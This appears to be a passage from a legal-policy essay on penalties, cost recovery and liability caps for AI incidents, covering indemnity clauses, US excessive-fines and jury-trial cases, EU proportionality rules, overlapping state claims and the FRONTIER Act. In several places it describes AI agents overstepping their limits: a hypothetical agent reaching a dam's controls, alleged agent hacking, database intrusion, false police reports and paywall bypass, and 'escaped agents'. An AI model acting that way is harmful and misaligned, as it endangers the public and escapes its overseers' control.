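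Dickinson Wright reports that one big AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Terms from the software company Splunk appear to go further. In *how vendors deflect liability for ai risk*, PromptArmor tentatively reads them as requiring customers to indemnify Splunk against claims over misuse, misconfiguration or a failure to supervise the AI.

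These contracts normally bind only the companies that agreed to them. The state in the hospital example could still collect its $12 million from the developer, but the contract could change how much the developer gets back from the contractor. If the contract limited the contractor's liability to $500,000 in fees, and the clause covered contribution claims, the developer would bear $11.5 million instead of $8.4 million. If the contractor had agreed to indemnify the developer in full, it would owe the developer all $12 million, though a small testing company might be unable to pay.

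Large developers can often dictate terms to small customers, so the final cost may fall on the party with the least bargaining power rather than the one that could have prevented the accident. California law limits this by making contracts unenforceable if they excuse a company from responsibility for its own fraud, wilful injury or violations of law.

Under Superfund, a company with an indemnity remains liable to the government, but it can still enforce the indemnity against the company that gave it. An AI statute could copy this rule so that private contracts don't delay the state's claim.

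## When is a penalty or a bill out of proportion?

A court can divide a bill correctly among several companies and still charge too much in total. It can judge the total against the harm done, how much blame the developer deserves, or what the developer can afford. These comparisons often lead to the same conclusion, but they can conflict after an AI near miss.

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue knows that its test network is connected to the internet and runs a hacking test anyway. An agent reaches the controls of a dam, but a technician happens to notice and cuts the connection. Nobody gets hurt. The state spends $300,000 checking the dam, then asks a court for a $100 million penalty.

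The penalty looks absurd compared with the harm, since it is more than 300 times what the incident cost. But the developer knowingly endangered everyone downstream and only luck prevented a flood, so the penalty looks fair given how much the developer is to blame. The developer can also easily afford the penalty, since it takes in $100 million in less than 18 hours.

Counting the risk as well as the actual harm would reduce the conflict. If the test had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a $5 billion flood, the expected loss was $100 million, the same as the penalty. But the probability and the flood damage would both be rough estimates. The $300,000 bill is much easier to justify, because the state spent that money.

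The comparisons can also conflict in the opposite direction. A careful developer with $40 million in assets might release a model that causes $200 million of harm. Under strict liability it would owe the full $200 million, which is proportionate to the harm but not to the developer's blame or means. That is harsh, but somebody has to bear the loss, and the victims did even less to cause it.

### American limits on punishment

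The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution bans "excessive fines". The ban covers payments to a government that are at least partly a punishment, even in a civil case.

In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The government wanted to keep all of the money, although taking it abroad would have been legal if he had reported it. The Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the forfeiture would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence. The man had deprived the government only of information, and the sentencing guidelines set a maximum fine of $5,000.

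This reasoning could help AI developers, since most violations of the state frontier AI laws also involve missing information. But emergency staff can learn about a growing danger from an incident report, so withholding one can be much worse than failing to declare lawful cash.

In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the US Supreme Court extended the ban on excessive fines to the states. Indiana had seized a $42,000 Land Rover from a man convicted of a drug offence that carried a maximum fine of $10,000. Indiana's highest court later ruled in his favour, partly because he had so little money. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether the ban protects companies, but California's courts have applied it to them.

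The main California case is *People ex rel. Lockyer v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co.* (2005). The company had given away cigarettes at public events, and a trial judge imposed a penalty of about $14.8 million. The California Supreme Court sent the amount back for further consideration and listed four factors:

1. how much the defendant was to blame;
2. how the penalty relates to the harm;
3. what penalties similar statutes set;
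4. whether the defendant can pay.

A defendant's great wealth can make a penalty easier to uphold. In the pelvic mesh case against Johnson & Johnson, the appeal court accepted the remaining $302 million penalty partly because it was less than half a percent of the company's net worth.

The third factor may be OpenAI's best argument if a judge in California's suit counts a very large number of violations. SB 53, the legislature's 2025 law for frontier developers, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, even for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that an older consumer law should not produce a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars for less serious statements. The state could answer that SB 53's maximum, like the consumer law's, applies per violation, and that deception is worse when it misleads more people.

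The Constitution's guarantee of due process separately limits punitive damages in private lawsuits. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a customer after a fatal car crash. The Utah courts awarded the customer and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck down the punitive award and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. Courts must consider how badly the defendant behaved, the ratio of the award to the actual or potential harm, and the civil penalties for similar conduct. A defendant's wealth can't justify an otherwise excessive award.

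This is a serious problem for Gabriel Weil's proposal to charge developers for disasters that did not happen. In the earlier example, a patient who was owed $1 million received another $10 million, already ten times her compensation. Deterring developers correctly would require an award of 100 times her compensation. The Supreme Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury can't punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and most victims of the disaster Weil has in mind would be outside the patient's lawsuit. A civil penalty would work better for his purpose, because a state can sue on behalf of everyone the developer endangered.

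**Repayment of actual costs** generally falls outside both limits, because it compensates the public and doesn't punish the developer. If a statute let an agency collect double its costs, the amount above its actual costs could count as a fine. Disgorgement is harder to classify. In 2017, the Supreme Court treated it as a penalty when deciding how long the federal securities regulator had to sue, and in 2020 the Court generally limited the amount the regulator could recover to a wrongdoer's net profits.

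A repayment law can still be unfair if it applies to conduct too far in the past. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court blocked a law that charged a company for retired miners' health care decades after the company had left the coal business. A law covering the Hugging Face attack would be much less vulnerable to this objection, since it would apply to conduct only a few months or years old.

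### Who decides on a penalty?

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud through its own in-house judges. Dozens of other federal agencies impose penalties, so the ruling put many of their powers in doubt.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) soon faced a similar challenge to fines it had imposed on four mobile phone companies over their handling of customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. One appeals court threw out AT&T's fine because the FCC had imposed it without a jury, but two others upheld the rest.

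On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC. Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the FCC's orders are not binding. A company can refuse to pay without owing interest, and the government must then prove its case to a jury from the beginning. Justice Thomas agreed with this reasoning but wanted to refund the companies, which had paid because they believed they had to.

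A federal AI regulator could therefore investigate an incident and propose a penalty, but it could not force a developer to pay without offering a jury trial. The Congressional Research Service notes that under many existing statutes, an agency must rely on the Justice Department to bring the case, and the department could decline. A regulator's penalties could then depend on whether the current administration wanted to sue.

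Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July, the government would seek penalties directly in court, but the bill has an unusual rule for emergencies. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a dangerous model, and a developer that disobeyed would owe up to $10 million a day. The developer could not dispute the validity of a final order in the penalty case and would have to challenge it separately before a federal judge in Washington, DC. The developer might object that this leaves a jury much less to decide than in the FCC's cases, although the government could reply that the order itself is a safety measure and not a punishment.

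The Seventh Amendment does not apply to state courts. In *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020), the California Supreme Court held that judges decide government claims under the Unfair Competition Law, even when the government seeks civil penalties, so OpenAI will probably not get a jury on that part of California's suit. In New York and Illinois, any right to a jury over the agencies' $1,000 daily penalties would depend on state law.

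### The European test

Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits penalties whose severity is disproportionate to the offence. The article refers to criminal offences, but the EU's courts can treat a severe administrative fine as criminal for this purpose. Article 101 of the AI Act also requires fines on model providers to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive".

Article 101's criteria, such as the gravity and duration of the violation, don't include ability to pay as a separate factor, though the 3 percent maximum depends on the provider's turnover. If the dam developer sold the same model in Europe and broke the act's rules, it could owe up to $1.5 billion. A $100 million fine would be about 7 percent of that maximum, so a European court might accept it more readily than an American court would.

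There is no jury, but the Court of Justice can review the whole decision and cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so a provider that appeals risks paying more.

### One incident, many claims

The total of several charges may be unreasonable even if each charge is reasonable. OpenAI already faces many lawsuits. A recent one is Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies in San Francisco in November.

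These lawsuits do not all seek money for the same harm. The nonprofits, and LASST in its own case, want a court order and no damages. According to the Associated Press, at least eight other states had already sued over ChatGPT's effects on its users. British Columbia's suit concerns a shooting. California's appears to be the only reported case seeking civil penalties specifically over the Hugging Face attack.

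A future incident could easily produce many bills at once. The nonprofits' complaint alleges that AI agents tried to hack a New Mexico university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. Agents from more than one company were involved, but a single group of escaped agents could affect as many public bodies, and each body could send its own bill.

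The table uses the earlier example of the agent that disabled a state's hospitals and led to a $12 million invoice. It assumes that every claimant has a legal right to sue and that the developer reported the incident late in three states. The new amounts are invented.

| Claim | Amount demanded | Amount owed after credits | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's invoice, including the hospitals' lost income | $12m | $12m | Nobody has paid it yet |
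| Federal claim for the money it reimbursed to the state | $7.5m | $0 | The state can pass on $7.5m of what it collects |
| The hospitals' own suit for lost income | $2m | $0 | The invoice already includes it |
| Refunds to misled customers | $3m | $3m | The customers' loss is separate |
| The developer's profits from the misconduct | $8m | $5m | The refunds have already taken $3m |
| Penalties for late reports in three states | $3m | $3m | Each state went without its own warning |
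| **Total** | **$35.5m** | **$23m** | |

A simple credit rule would remove $12.5 million of double charging. Superfund's version stops anyone from collecting the same removal costs again under another law. IBTimes UK reports that California's suit seeks both the return of money to customers and the surrender of profits, so it may need a similar rule. If OpenAI refunds a subscription, the same payment should not also count as profit.

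Deciding whether penalties overlap is harder. Each state can say that the developer broke a separate duty to it, but the developer may have made only one decision to delay reporting. If all 50 states copied New York's law, one late report could cost the developer $50 million. The constitutional ban on double jeopardy would not protect the developer, because it doesn't stop different states from punishing the same act and generally doesn't apply to civil penalties.

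The EU has a better rule for cases where two authorities punish the same conduct. In 2022, the Court of Justice held that two sets of proceedings can be lawful if clear rules make them predictable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the total penalty matches the seriousness of the conduct. In that case, Belgium's postal regulator and its competition authority had both fined the postal company bpost over the same discount scheme, and the competition authority had subtracted the regulator's fine from its own.

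American legislatures could require a court to consider what a developer has already paid elsewhere for the same act. They should treat those payments as a credit and not a complete defence. Otherwise a developer could settle cheaply with the most lenient state and owe the others nothing.

A single proceeding can achieve the same result. After the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP agreed to pay about $20.8 billion in one settlement with the federal government and five states, covering penalties, environmental damage and economic losses. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the US attorney general sued over a violation, state attorneys general could not bring new suits under the act over the same violation, and a court would pause any they had already filed. But two states could still sue before the federal government did, and the restriction would not cover claims under the states' own laws.

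Coordination between countries would be weaker, because no court can force a foreign government to give a credit. However, American courts generally refuse to collect another country's penalties, so a developer with most of its assets in the United States has some protection from punishment abroad. These courts are usually more willing to enforce a foreign judgment for compensation.

### Has federal law replaced the state penalties?

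No federal statute had overridden the state frontier AI laws by the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the administration's main attempts so far: an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission.

The order, from December 2025, created a Justice Department team to challenge state AI laws in court. After Illinois passed its law in July, Wilson Sonsini (2026) wrote that the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law, but that Illinois's might be more open to a challenge because it requires annual audits.

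The FRONTIER Act could change this. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws the Act targets.

The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation and counts each day as a new violation, so a report filed 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. The penalty would apply to every frontier developer, including those with less than $500 million in revenue. The bill also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt, so a developer would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

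According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), the bill and the White House's framework would both leave generally applicable laws in place. California's unfair competition and nuisance claims would therefore probably survive. A state cost-recovery statute for AI incidents would not be a generally applicable law, but it would probably survive too, because repaying response costs isn't one of the three areas the bill would preempt.

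Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On November 19, she published an outline under which it would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. The full text is not yet public, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

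The new version would make penalties more likely to accumulate, since a developer could owe both federal and state penalties for the same late report. Illinois, for example, lets a developer follow an approved federal standard instead of some of the state's own rules, but Wilson Sonsini notes that failing to meet that standard then also violates the Illinois act. Congress could solve the problem by keeping the stricter state duties but requiring courts to credit one penalty against another.

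### Should the law cap what a developer owes?

A legislature needs a much better reason to cap repayment or damages than to cap penalties, because a cap on penalties limits punishment, while a cap on repayment or damages moves a real loss from the developer to somebody else.

Predictability is the best argument for setting a maximum on a penalty or a bill. A developer, its lenders and its insurer can plan for a maximum of $10 billion more easily than for a figure that depends on a jury or on how many states sue. Insurability is a weaker argument, because an insurer can already limit its exposure by writing a maximum into the policy.

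Bankruptcy already limits what a small company can lose, so a $10 billion cap on liability would protect only companies worth more than that. This weakens the argument that caps are needed because unlimited liability would deter new companies and leave the market to the largest ones. A cap low enough to help small developers would leave more of their risk with the public.

The argument against caps is that someone else has to bear the loss above the cap. If an AI disaster in California cost $20 billion and the law capped the developer's liability at $10 billion, the other $10 billion would come to about $250 for each resident if taxpayers covered it. If they didn't, the injured people and damaged businesses would bear it. Either way, most of the people bearing the loss would have had no say in the risk.

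Lawmakers have differed on whether to cap liability. The US Supreme Court upheld the limit on nuclear liability in 1978, partly because Congress had promised to act if the damage from an accident exceeded it. The EU's old product liability rules let a country cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by the same defect at €70 million or more, but the revised directive removes that option.

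If a legislature adopts a cap, it should decide who gets paid first. When claims exceed the cap, any money a government recovers for police overtime leaves less for people with medical bills. Injured people should be paid first, because they can't spread their unpaid costs over millions of taxpayers as a government can. Public response costs should come next. Penalties should not count toward the cap and should be payable only after both.
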